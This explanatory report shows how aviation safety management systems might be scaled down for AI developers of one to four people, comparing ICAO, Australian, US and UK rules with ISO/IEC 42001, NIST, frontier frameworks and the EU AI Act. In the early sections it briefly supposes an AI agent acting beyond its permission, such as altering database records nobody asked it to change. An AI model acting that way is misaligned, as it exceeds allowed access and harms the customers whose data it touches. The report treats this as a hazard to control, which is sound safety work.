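# Safety management systems for very small AI developers where one person holds every safety role

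## What a safety management system is and who the very small AI developers are

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's standing set of policies, processes and records for managing safety. People use it to find hazards, reduce the risks they pose, check that the controls work and keep one another informed. Civil aviation has one of the most developed versions, built on standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

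Large airlines and airports have whole departments for safety management. A charter operator with two aircraft or a repair shop with three mechanics does not, and aviation regulators have spent about two decades working out what such a company should do instead. Very small AI developers now have the same problem, because a safety management system is designed around several distinct safety roles and they may have only one person to fill them all. Aviation's rules may not suit them, though, because aircraft and AI products fail in different ways.

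### The four components and twelve elements

ICAO divides an SMS into four components with twelve elements in total, and treats these as the minimum for a provider of any size. The table uses the names from ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), which apply from 26 November 2026. Annex 19 is the part of the international aviation convention that deals with safety management. ICAO wrote the framework for aviation, so the last column adapts it to AI.

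| Component | Elements | What it means for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy, objectives and resources | Management commitment; safety accountability and responsibilities; appointment of key safety personnel; coordination of emergency response planning; SMS documentation | A short signed statement of what the product must not do, with the name of the person who can switch it off |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; safety risk assessment and mitigation | Listing what could go wrong, such as an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own) that acts beyond its permission |
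| Safety assurance | Safety performance measurement and monitoring; management of change; continual improvement of the SMS | Checking that the agent's limits still hold, and assessing the risk again before replacing the underlying model |
| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication | Making sure that staff, contractors and customers know the hazards and know where to report a problem |

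The safety policy sets out who is responsible for what. The accountable executive is the one person who answers for safety and can commit money and stop work. The safety manager runs the system day to day and advises the executive. ICAO requires the accountable executive to sign the policy, which must commit the necessary resources, explain how staff report safety problems, and state what behaviour the company will not accept and when it will not discipline anyone. ICAO treats the safety manager as a function that somebody must carry out, but that person need not be a separate employee.

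The Safety Management International Collaboration Group, through which aviation regulators develop common guidance, adapted all this for small companies in *SMS for Small Organizations* (2015). The group tells owners who are unsure who the accountable executive is that "it is probably you". The manual can be short and mostly point to procedures the company already has. Emergency planning needs more thought in an AI company, which has no fire brigade to coordinate with. The nearest equivalent is probably a list of whom to call, and in what order, when the product starts causing harm: the model supplier, the hosting provider and the customers at risk.

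Safety risk management centres on a hazard log, a running list of known hazards with their risk ratings, controls and open actions. In a very small aviation company, a notebook in the crew room is enough. Entries can come from something that has already happened or from something that only looks unsafe. If a coding agent has the password to a customer's database, for example, the hazard is that it can change records nobody asked it to change. The consequence might be a few lost orders at one company and a few lost medical notes at another, so the same hazard can deserve very different ratings. The developer judges how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, then either accepts the risk or reduces it, for instance by giving the agent read-only access. Larger companies often use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, to make this judgement, but the group thinks a very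 small company may not need one.

Safety assurance means checking that safety measures still work, such as whether the read-only setting is still in effect three months later. Most small operators have too few accidents to learn anything from the number, so the group advises companies to count more frequent events, such as hazards that staff report and resolve. It also warns against reading much into small figures. A rise from one incident a year to two is a 100% increase but means little, while a rise from 50 to 55 is more informative. When the business grows, a rate per thousand flights is more reliable than a yearly count, and an AI developer could count per thousand agent runs in the same way. A growing number of voluntary hazard reports usually means that people trust the system, so the company should want more of them.

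Management of change belongs to the same component. In aviation it covers a new aircraft type, the departure of an experienced colleague, or a move by the maintenance firm. For an AI developer the obvious case is a new version of the underlying model, which can alter how the product behaves even though nobody at the company has changed the code. The group also wants an audit at least once a year by somebody independent of the process being audited. It admits that even companies of five to twenty people may find this hard.

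Safety promotion in a very small company can be very simple. Staff may read the manual and sign for it, and they may report hazards by word of mouth as long as somebody writes the report down.

### Why aviation stopped waiting for accidents

For much of its history, aviation learned about safety mainly by investigating crashes and fixing what had failed. These lessons come only after people have died, and as crashes become rarer, they come too seldom to guide safety work. Tony Barrell, who led the regulatory response to the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 men, saw an "awful sameness" in such events, nearly always a lack of forethought and analysis with poor management behind it. His remark opens *Safety management system basics* (2014), a guide from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). If accidents do share causes, a company can look for those causes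 beforehand, and it will find far more of them than it will ever have accidents. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) was first published in 2006. CASA also describes a 1998 study of two bases of Kendall Airlines, an Australian regional carrier. The base with a formal safety programme collected 48 hazard reports in eight months, while the other collected nine, some of them complaints about management. The study covered one airline and measured reports and staff attitudes, so it gives some reason to think that a simple programme helps reveal hazards, but no direct evidence that it reduces crashes.

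### Size and complexity are separate questions

*SMS for Small Organizations* calls an organisation with five to twenty staff "small" and one with fewer than five "very small". It adds that a national regulator may set different size bands, and lawmakers have done so when deciding which AI companies get lighter duties. By the aviation bands, which matter most for this report, a very small AI developer has up to four people.

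Headcount is a poor measure of how much harm a company can do. The group therefore asks operators to consider the complexity of their work separately: the terrain they fly in, the kinds of flight they offer, how many types of aircraft they keep, how many bases they run and how much they contract out. Most of these have a rough counterpart in AI. Terrain corresponds to the setting in which a tool is used, which is more hazardous for a tool that serves hospital pharmacists than for one that writes birthday cards. The fleet corresponds to the number of models and the number of outside tools they can operate, and contracted work corresponds to dependence on someone else's model.

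A very small company can have a more complex and hazardous product than a larger one. Two people might run an agent that moves money between client accounts, while a company of eighteen sells a tool that suggests headlines. Any scheme that sets safety duties by headcount alone will require too little of the first company or too much of the second. CASA holds that the structure of the system stays the same for everyone and that the detail should reflect the size, complexity and particular risks of the operation. That leaves open how much detail a company can omit before an element exists only on paper.

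### Three companies in which one person holds every safety role

The phrase "one person holds every safety role" can describe three companies that have rather little in common.

In a one-person company, the developer writes the code, decides when to release it, keeps the hazard log and answers the customer when something breaks. ICAO expects the safety manager to report to the accountable executive, but here they are the same person. No colleague can notice what the developer has missed. Hazard reports can come only from users or the company that supplies the model, so a visible reporting address does more for safety than any internal procedure. On the other hand, no information gets lost between people, and it is always clear who was responsible.

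In some small teams, the founder is also the safety lead. The collaboration group suggests that in very small aviation companies, the accountable executive might also look after the SMS. The founder can halt a release or pay for a fix without asking anyone, an authority that many safety managers in large companies would like to have. Colleagues can spot hazards, and engineers can check each other's work. But it is hard for them to object to a release, because the founder pays them and probably wants the product out.

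The last case is a single safety hire under a founder. The hire does the risk assessments, keeps the log and trains the other employees. Strictly speaking, two people hold safety roles, since the founder remains the accountable executive, but in practice the hire does all the safety work. The hire tends to lack authority. Someone who can write a memo against a release but cannot delay it by a day has a very limited safety role. If the hire leaves, the company also loses most of its knowledge of its own hazards.

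All three involve some role conflict, a conflict of interest that arises when the same person makes a decision and judges its safety. The conflict is total in the company of one and milder in the company with a safety hire, provided the founder listens to that person.

### How many there are and what they build

The number of very small AI developers is hard to establish. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, part of an annual series covering 2022 to 2025, counted 5,862 AI companies in the country, 58% more than in 2023. Much of the growth was among "diversified" companies, for which AI is only part of the business. The study also reported that the share of micro businesses had risen by ten percentage points.

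The figure for the share itself comes from a weaker source. About 58% of companies in 2023 (2,150 of 3,713) were micro, according to a personal website's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*. Adding the ten-point rise would make roughly two-thirds of the 2024 companies micro, or close to 4,000. Because this estimate is calculated from a second-hand figure, it is reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

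Even a firm figure would not answer the question. A micro business in British statistics normally has fewer than ten employees, so the category includes all of the very small band and much of the small one. A count of companies also misses individuals who publish an agent without setting up a company, and these figures cover only one country. They do support the claim that micro businesses are a large and growing part of the British AI sector, so fitting an SMS to a handful of people is not a marginal problem.

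There is even less information on what very small developers build. According to the same website's summary, 69% of dedicated AI companies focused on products in 2023 and a growing share offered services, but the summary does not break the answers down by company size. Training a leading model costs far more than four people usually have, so most very small developers presumably build on a model that another company trained, and many now let it act through tools.

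If that is right, two hazards deserve early attention: what the product can do with its access, and what happens when the supplier changes the model. The collaboration group tells aviation companies to write their safety requirements into supplier contracts and to check that suppliers meet them. A repair shop may well agree to that, but a large model provider is unlikely to negotiate with a company of four. The company will have to rely on the provider's published notices and its own tests before each model change.

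### What the existing AI frameworks cover

Ready-made systems also exist outside aviation. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets out requirements for an AI management system, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. It applies to organisations of any size, including sole traders. It has the same basic structure as the ISO standard for quality management. According to CASA, quality management focuses on the product, while an SMS focuses on safety and puts more emphasis on how people contribute to it.

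The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for under each.

Large AI companies have also written frameworks that set out how they intend to handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper was published in December 2025 and has since been revised. In the revised version, the median score is 18%. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scores lowest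 at 8%. A company that copied the best provision among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

The next table compares the aviation components with all three. The last column draws on the SaferAI scores. The rest is a judgement about coverage, and other readers might grade some of it differently.

| Component | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | Large companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
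| Safety policy | Strong on leadership, policy and roles; thin on emergency planning | Strong on policy and roles; no single accountable executive | Most describe how they decide on a release; few name a risk owner |
| Safety risk management | Strong: risk assessment, treatment and impact assessment | Strong: the bulk of the framework | Detailed on a few catastrophic risks; almost nothing on finding unknown ones |
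| Safety assurance | Strong: monitoring, internal audit and management review | Good on testing and monitoring; thin on audit and management of change | Thin: seven of twelve score zero on internal audit |
| Safety promotion | Covers training, awareness and the reporting of concerns, briefly | Covers training and culture in outline | Thin: eight of twelve score 10% or less on risk culture |

The median score of 18% needs careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with good habits scores badly if its document is vague, and a company can score well even if it breaks its promises. The researchers describe their criteria as an aspiration that reflects industries with decades of practice. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they had scored, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The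 pattern of gaps is more useful than the overall scores. No company scored above 10% on finding risks that nobody has yet listed. A very small developer who copied one of these documents would inherit that gap, and in a new product an unlisted risk may well be the one that matters. Some parts are still worth borrowing, such as the provisions for letting staff raise concerns safely, on which Anthropic and G42 both scored 90%. Even a company of four can afford to promise that it won't punish people for reporting, since the promise costs nothing.

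A lack of people causes the most trouble in safety assurance, because the sources that cover it in any depth call for someone other than the person who did the work to check it. ISO requires a company to choose objective and impartial auditors. NIST recommends reviewers who did not build the system, or independent assessors from outside. The aviation group wants the same independence in its yearly audit. A one-person company cannot provide this independence from its own staff.

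But more staff alone does not solve the problem. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA could all afford an internal auditor for AI risk, but their frameworks are among the seven that scored zero on this measure. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer. Anthropic has one, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether the officer is meant to make those decisions or to challenge them.

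## Keeping every element or dropping those that need a second person

Parts of a safety management system assume that a company has at least two people. A reporting policy needs somebody to make the report and somebody else to receive it, and a plan for delegating authority in an emergency needs a deputy. Aviation regulators disagree about what a company without a second person should do with these parts. Australia makes every operator keep all twelve elements of the system but lets it scale each one down. The United States also requires a safety management system but exempts a pilot who does everything alone from thirteen requirements.

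### Australia shrinks every element and omits none

Australia's regulator, CASA, publishes two sample manuals, one for ordinary operators and a shorter one for "micro-operators", which have up to ten people in safety-critical jobs. This range includes the companies this report calls "very small" and some it calls "small". CASA's *Guide to Sample Safety Management System Manual (SMSM)* (2026), issued in April, explains how to adapt the two manuals. CASA expects operators to rewrite any procedure that does not suit them, but they may not leave out an element because it seems irrelevant to a company of their size.

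This follows from Australian flight operations law, which mostly sets the result an operator must achieve and leaves the method open. Every operator has to find hazards, for example, but can do so with a cloud reporting platform or with a paper form and a box. CASA also warns that a manual on its own is not an SMS, because the system consists of people and what they do. On this view, an operator that leaves out an element leaves a safety job undone, even if its manual was already short.

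A small company can do safety tasks less often, write less down and use simpler tools. The micro-operator's manual has no diagram of reporting lines, and it covers safety accountabilities and the appointment of safety staff in a single subsection. A company can list hazards in a spreadsheet, record a lunchroom safety briefing in a handwritten note and use a simple checklist as its emergency plan. For companies of one to five people, CASA suggests giving a copy of the plan to an outside organisation, such as a fuel supplier or another operator, and training it to start the emergency response if it hears that something may have gone wrong.

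Other parts, such as the safety policy and the promise to treat people fairly when they report their own mistakes, should look much the same in every company. Embarrassment and fear of blame discourage reporting in companies of all sizes.

The guide suggests these minimum frequencies for ordinary operators and micro-operators:

| Activity | Ordinary operator | Micro-operator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review team meeting | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
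| Test or review of the emergency response plan | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Use of the internal reporting system | Monitor only | Monitor only |
| Review of safety information from outside sources | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Management review | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Internal audit of the SMS | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Initial or refresher SMS training | Each training event | Each training event |
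| Safety meeting for staff | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |

Micro-operators do four of the eight activities half as often as ordinary operators and the other four just as often. For emergency planning, the task itself also differs, which the table does not show. The ordinary manual recommends a yearly desktop exercise based on an imagined emergency, while a micro-operator only has to review its emergency planning document, for instance to check whether the telephone numbers still work.

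An operator can lengthen or shorten these suggested intervals, but whatever interval it writes into its manual becomes binding, and CASA inspectors may check whether the operator has kept to it. An operator that promises monthly meetings and holds four a year has broken its own rules, even though four would have met the suggested minimum. A very small operator therefore has good reason to put few commitments in its manual and keep all of them.

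The 24-month audit interval is twice as long as the yearly interval that the 2015 international guidance recommends for companies of every size. It would also suit most AI developers badly, because a supplier could replace the model under an AI product several times in that period, while a charter company may fly the same two aircraft throughout. An AI developer would do better to check the affected parts of the system at each model change and rely on scheduled audits only as a fallback.

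### Present, suitable, operating and effective

CASA judges each component and element by four criteria. An element is present if the manual documents it, and suitable if it fits the size, nature and complexity of the organisation. It is operating if people use it and their work leaves records, and effective if it achieves its intended safety results. CASA looks for the first two when a company sets up its SMS and generally assesses the other two later, during scheduled inspections.

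Suppose a lone AI developer wants users to report whenever an agent does something they did not ask for. The reporting process is present once the manual describes it, and suitable if a busy user can make a report in a minute or two. It is operating once reports arrive and the developer enters them in the hazard log. It becomes effective, and makes people safer, only if the developer then fixes hazards that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

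CASA treats an element as present only if it is in the manual, and as operating or effective only if it is present. If a developer always checks an agent's permissions before a release but has never written this down, the check would not count as present. A one-person company may need the written record more than others do, because no colleague can confirm that the habit exists or carry it on if the developer forgets.

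The same four words create a problem for Australia's own rule. A one-person company can write a policy on how it will treat employees who report mistakes, but with no employees, the policy would be "present" but never "operating". CASA partly avoids this problem by counting contractors in safety-critical work as personnel, so the policy would apply if a lone operator hired a freelance pilot. The policy would still cover nobody if the company had no contractors.

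### A whole manual on two pages

A manual that keeps every element can be short. *SMS for Small Organizations* includes a two-page sample for a company of one or two people. In its safety policy, the company gives staying in business as a reason to care about safety, aims to cause no aircraft accidents, and promises fair treatment for honest mistakes. The accountable manager is also the safety manager and pays for outside expertise when necessary. The manual then lists who holds the emergency plan and gives an email address and telephone number for reporting hazards.

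The hazard log in this manual has four columns: the issue, what could happen, what the company is doing about it, and who will do it by when. The log for companies of five to twenty people also has columns for severity and likelihood. In the very small company, the person in charge updates the log every month and posts it where everybody can read it and point out what is missing. Significant changes to the business go into the same log. Once a year, the company reviews the whole system with the help of an independent auditor and holds a meeting where all staff can contribute.

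The guidance accepts spoken reports. It also lets a very small company do without a separate reporting policy if its people are closely involved in most of the work and feel free to raise safety problems. An owner will find it hard to judge whether employees feel free to speak up, because those who do not are unlikely to say so.

All twelve elements appear on the two pages, most in a sentence or two. The total paperwork is somewhat longer because the company must write its emergency plan and safety indicators separately. *SMS for Small Organizations* advises companies to ask their regulator whether such a short manual is acceptable. Most very small AI developers have no regulator to ask, so they must judge for themselves whether each sentence describes something they really do.

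Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had already taken a similar position in *Safety Management Systems* (2013), written for small, non-complex organisations. It treats all the elements as necessary for an effective SMS but lets the level of detail vary with size, complexity and risk. A new system can also be less developed than one that has been running for years. Some of the suggestions would be easy for an AI developer to adopt. For instance, the CAA counts customer complaints and warranty claims as safety data, and a software company could use its support emails and refund requests in the same way.

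### The United States lifts thirteen requirements from a lone pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required airlines to have a safety management system (SMS) in 2015. In January 2023 it proposed extending the requirement to charter and commuter operators and air tour companies. Trade associations objected that the FAA had designed the rules for large airlines and had never tested them on small operators. Some commenters wanted to exempt air tour companies with fewer than five employees. Several wanted to exempt single-pilot operators altogether, arguing that a lone pilot already does everything the rules require and that documenting each decision could distract from more important work. One commenter argued that the accidents described in the proposal gave no evidence that an SMS would have saved any one-person operator.

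In its final rule, *Safety Management Systems* (April 2024), the FAA refused to exempt anybody from the basic duty. It argued that passengers expect a safe flight whether the company employs one pilot or many, and that flying carries risk in companies of any size. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, supported the wider duty and thought the rules flexible enough for small operators. The FAA's argument is a good reason to give lone pilots some safety duties. But it is an argument from principle, and it doesn't provide the evidence the commenter wanted that this particular kind of duty would have prevented lone pilots' accidents.

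The FAA conceded that some specific requirements might be "impractical or illogical" for many single-pilot organisations, and listed thirteen exceptions in section 5.9(e) of the rule. The table groups these exceptions by the other person each requirement depends on.

| Person assumed | Requirement lifted | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who reports | A policy on how employees report hazards | 5.21(a)(4) |
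| | A policy on unacceptable behaviour and discipline | 5.21(a)(5) |
| | A confidential reporting system for employees, without fear of reprisal | 5.71(a)(7) |
| Someone to inform | Documenting the safety policy and communicating it throughout the organisation | 5.21(c) |
| | The accountable executive's own duty to communicate the policy | 5.25(b)(3) |
| | Communicating safety information | 5.93 |
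| | Keeping records of safety communications | 5.97(d) |
| Someone to delegate to | Defining managers' accountability for safety | 5.23(a)(2) |
| | Defining employees' accountability for safety | 5.23(a)(3) |
| | Identifying which levels of management may accept a risk | 5.23(b) |
| | Designating managers to run the SMS | 5.25(c) |
| | Delegating authority in an emergency | 5.27(a) |
| | Assigning employees' responsibilities in an emergency | 5.27(b) |

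Training is not on the list because, unlike reporting, it does not need a second person. A pilot can take a course alone, so the lone operator still has to train for the SMS.

Most of the system still applies. The pilot must set safety objectives, sign a safety policy and review it regularly. Before relying on a new safety measure, the pilot must analyse the operation, identify hazards, assess the risks and decide whether the measure would make them acceptable. The pilot must also monitor, audit, investigate incidents and correct weaknesses. The pilot must keep records of risk decisions for as long as the safety measure is relevant, and records of safety checks for at least five years. The policy must include a code of ethics for "all employees", and the FAA did not exempt companies that have no employees.

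The pilot also keeps two duties towards other organisations. The pilot must warn anyone who contributes to the safety of the service about hazards they could deal with, and must investigate hazard notices from outside.

The exceptions remove two of the twelve elements, safety communication and the separate appointment of a safety manager, and the other ten still apply at least in part. A lone Australian operator would have to write down who acts as safety manager and how the company communicates about safety, while an American one could leave both out. Judging by the two-page sample manual, leaving them out would save a few paragraphs, so the two countries differ more in principle than in workload.

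The FAA also scales the remaining parts to fit the organisation. It had proposed deleting the sentence that ties an SMS to an organisation's size, scope and complexity, but kept it after receiving comments. It also dropped a plan to make every operator write a description of its organisation, because operators already supply that information in other documents. An AI developer could likewise rely on a customer contract or a technical document that already lists what an agent can do.

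Few companies qualify for the thirteen exceptions, because one pilot must perform all the functions needed for safe operation. The FAA takes these to include refuelling, flight planning, weight calculations, preventive maintenance, coordinating any other maintenance and making the financial decisions that affect safety. The FAA's *Part 5 FAQ*, dated 17 June 2025, still includes the exceptions and confirms that a single pilot with several employees must meet every applicable requirement. It is less clear whether a pilot whose only helper is a bookkeeper qualifies, because the bookkeeper has no part in flying but might well decide whether the company can afford a repair.

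For AI developers, this means the American approach would help only one-person companies. A founder with two engineers or a single safety hire would get no relief.

There is also little experience to judge it by. Operators who held their authorisation before 28 May 2024 have until 28 May 2027 to put an SMS in place and declare that they comply, although companies that apply later need one from the start. FAA inspectors first check an existing operator's SMS during routine oversight, after the operator has started using it.

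### Whether a confidential channel means anything in a company of one

The FAA's reason for dropping confidential reporting is that the same person would make and receive the report. Confidential reporting means that only the few people who handle reports know who made them. The FAA's reason is plainly right inside a one-person company, where there is nobody else to keep the reporter's identity from. CASA distinguishes confidential reporting from anonymous reporting, in which even the people handling reports don't know who made them. It considers anonymity impractical in most cases because nobody can go back to the reporter with questions.

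Besides keeping names secret, a reporting system can also help a company find and fix the causes of mistakes. The CAA guidance gives the example of an invented repair company where an engineer finds that a bolt in an aircraft's flight controls has no locking wire. His report leads to an investigation, which traces the mistake to a maintenance check some weeks earlier. The check was running late and the aircraft was due to fly. The aircraft had flown several times since, and a second inspection meant to catch such errors had missed this one. The company rates the risk as unacceptable and introduces new worksheets and a system for tracking maintenance errors.

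Confidentiality helps in that company because the report exposes a colleague's mistake and perhaps a manager's impatience. A lone developer who discovers a comparable mistake, such as a permission left open since the last release, has nobody to fear. The more likely failure is that the developer closes the permission without recording why it was left open. The cause may have been a rushed release that the developer is about to repeat. A one-person company therefore still needs one part of a reporting system, the habit of writing down its own mistakes and what led to them. The American rule still requires the pilot to investigate incidents, but a mistake that has not yet hurt anyone might not count as an incident.

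Users and contractors can also report problems, and some of them have good reasons to want confidentiality. A freelance tester may worry that she will lose her next contract if she criticises a product. A nurse may want to report a dangerous answer from an AI tool without her hospital learning that she relied on it. Even a lone developer can protect these people by keeping their names out of any hazard log that customers see and by promising not to drop a contractor for raising a problem.

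The aviation guide *SMS for Small Organizations* recommends asking customers and other organisations to report safety problems with whatever the company has supplied. The CAA wants people in connected organisations to take part in the reporting system and to know how to report, what to report and to whom. The lone American pilot must investigate hazard notices from outside, but is exempt from the duty to provide a confidential reporting channel without reprisals, which covered only employees. No remaining duty specifically requires the pilot to invite reports from passengers or contractors.

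In aviation this may do little harm. Other operators and manufacturers required to have an SMS must also report hazards to anyone who could address them, so a lone pilot will get some warnings without asking. An AI developer probably has much less of a network, so its public reporting address matters more. A short promise of confidentiality belongs beside that address, even though a confidential channel for employees would be pointless in a one-person company.

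The exception for records is harder to defend. According to the FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024), operators must keep their hazard notices to other organisations for at least 24 months. A lone pilot must still send these notices but need not keep copies. Having no colleagues cannot explain this exception, because the notices go outside the company. Keeping an email takes little effort and could matter a great deal to an AI developer. If the developer warns a customer that an agent can overwrite medical notes and the customer keeps using it, the email shows what the customer knew.

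The risks of sending a hazard notice to another business are mainly a reason to keep the notice short and limited to what the recipient needs to know. Companies that commented on the American rule feared that these notices would reveal trade secrets or create legal liability, and the FAA admitted that it could not protect information that one company gives to another. Deleting the sender's own copy does little to reduce these risks, since the recipient still has the notice.

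The cut-off at one person also looks odd for companies just above it. In a company of three, a founder who reads a confidential report can usually guess who wrote it. CASA accepts that small organisations may be unable to hide a reporter's identity completely, because colleagues will already know about the event. Yet an American pilot with a few employees must provide the full confidential reporting system. Confidentiality gives employees in such small companies little protection, so the promise not to punish them matters more, and the founder has to be seen to keep it.

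### Exceptions that suit aircraft better than AI

Most of the thirteen exceptions would suit a one-person AI developer equally well. Such a company has no use for a disciplinary policy, levels of management or a definition of what its employees are accountable for.

Emergency authority still needs a second person, because an AI agent keeps working at night, over the holidays and while its developer is in hospital, and somebody must be able to stop it. The FAA presumably lifted the duty to delegate this authority because a lone pilot has nobody to delegate to. In aviation the consequences are usually limited, since the aircraft stays on the ground when the pilot falls ill at home. The Australian suggestion of sharing the emergency plan with an outside organisation therefore suits AI better than the American exception. The outsider might be a fellow developer or a major customer. Besides a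 copy of the plan, that person would need the access to switch the agent off, clear instructions about when to do so, and some practice.

Safety communication is also worth keeping, but a developer with no staff can direct it at customers instead. The American duty to warn other organisations covers only those that contribute to the safety of the service and could deal with the hazard, so it may not cover a customer who only suffers the consequences. AI customers need to know about a fault because they can often reduce the risk themselves, for instance by withdrawing an agent's access to a database until the developer has fixed the fault. The CAA likewise wants relevant safety information to reach users and contractors as well as staff.

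The American approach has another weakness for a company that expects to grow, because all thirteen requirements apply once the pilot no longer does everything alone. An AI founder who followed it would have to write a reporting policy, divide up responsibilities and plan safety communication just when a new colleague needed attention and the product was probably changing fast. The founder would also be deciding how to treat people who report mistakes after the first person who might report one had already arrived.

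A lone developer can avoid this by keeping a heading in the manual for each requirement that doesn't apply yet, with one line under it such as "There are no employees. From the first hire, anyone may report a hazard to the founder, and nobody will lose work for doing so." This takes an hour at most, and a job candidate can read the promise before accepting.

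## Lighter duties for small companies in AI law

The American exceptions for lone pilots depend on whether there is a second person. AI lawmakers mostly use company size instead, measured by staff or revenue, and ease some duties for small companies.

The EU has the most detailed version of this approach. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act of 2024 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It extended several kinds of relief to larger companies, but a company of three already had nearly all of that relief. If its product counts as high-risk, the company still faces many duties from December 2027.

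### Why lawmakers relieve small companies

A written procedure takes about as long to draft for a company of three people as for one of three hundred, and the smaller company has no compliance department to draft it. A large company can also pay lawyers to interpret vague requirements before official standards exist, whereas a very small one more or less needs a standard or a form to copy. The European Union said compliance had become a heavier burden than it expected, partly because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. It also noted that most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and that most of those are micro or small. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, small companies and industry groups had complained that some duties were too complex for the risks involved and that others duplicated existing product law.

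If relief stops at a fixed size, a growing company also suddenly faces the rules for large enterprises when it passes the limit. The EU therefore extended several measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 staff. Relief under the American aviation rule similarly ends abruptly at the second employee.

These arguments are about what compliance costs the company. They are not evidence that a small company's product does less harm, and the EU does not claim that it does. The amendments are supposed to leave the level of protection unchanged, so most of the relief concerns how a company shows that it complies.

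### Size does not decide which products are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists high-risk examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission considers that most AI systems carry limited or no risk. The high-risk duties do not apply to two people who sell a newsletter-writing tool, but they would apply if the same two people sold a CV-sorting tool.

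A company that gives somebody else's general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, according to the marked-up copy of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A developer can avoid the high-risk category in two ways. If its system falls under one of the listed uses but poses no significant risk, the developer can record that assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the assessment, which the authorities can ask to see. It also narrowed the term "safety component" for AI built into regulated products. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

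Both routes depend on the provider's own judgement of its product. In a very small company, the founder makes that judgement and also saves months of work if the product is judged not to be high-risk. The Act has no special safeguard against this conflict, although an authority can later reject the founder's reasoning.

### Article 17 and its thirteen aspects

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, with written policies, procedures and instructions. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects that the quality management system must cover. The table groups them under the four components of a safety management system, but only approximately, because the EU did not design the list around those components.

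| SMS component | Aspects of Article 17 |
|---|---|
| Safety policy | Strategy for complying with the law; accountability of management and staff; resources, including security of supply |
| Safety risk management | Risk management system; design control and verification; data management; technical specifications |
| Safety assurance | Quality control; testing; monitoring after sale; reporting of serious incidents; record-keeping |
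| Safety promotion | Communication with authorities, customers and other interested parties |

The compliance strategy covers management of change, since it must include procedures for modifying the system. But Article 17's list does not mention safety training, hazard reports from staff or a plan for emergencies. A separate article on "AI literacy" covers some of the training. Since July 2026 it has required providers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. A developer who wants a complete SMS would still have to add the rest of safety promotion to what Article 17 requires.

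The proportionality clause in the second paragraph of Article 17 requires the provider to carry out the thirteen aspects in proportion to the size of its organisation, but the provider must "in any event" keep the rigour and protection needed for the system to comply. A founder could therefore describe who is accountable for what in one paragraph, where a bank might need a committee structure, but could not omit the description. This is close to the Australian position in aviation. Article 17 has no exceptions like the American ones, so even a one-person company must set out the responsibilities of "management and other staff".

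It is still unclear how much reduction an authority will accept, though a European standard should eventually help. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes a draft issued in October 2025 that turns Article 17 into controls a company can apply and audit. According to *prEN 18286*, the listing by the Greek standards body ELOT, the draft is for providers of every size and lets them take size into account when they apply it. This repeats the proportionality clause but doesn't settle what a three-person company may shorten.

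### The simplified route in Article 63

Article 63 lets some companies meet certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. Until July 2026 it covered only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or total assets. It now covers all small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups. The EU generally defines an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in total assets.

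The company must not have "partner" or "linked" enterprises, a condition that a very small developer might not expect. Under the EU definition, a company usually has a partner once another enterprise holds at least 25% of its capital or votes. Some investors are exempt, including venture capital funds and, up to a limit, business angels. If a software group bought 30% of a three-person start-up, the start-up would probably lose the simplified route even if the group provided no staff to help with compliance. The proportionality clause would still apply to the start-up.

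The larger difficulty is that Article 63 does not specify which elements a company may simplify. The Commission must do so in guidelines, which it had already planned in the original proposal (available on IPEX, the parliamentary exchange). The Omnibus sets deadlines for several other guidance documents but not for this one. Until the guidelines appear, a small provider has the right to simplify some elements but cannot know which ones, so its safest course is to write a short procedure for each of the thirteen aspects.

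Article 63 also applies only to the quality management system. Its second paragraph, as reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, rules out any exemption from the Act's other duties. It names risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

### Shorter documents and smaller fines

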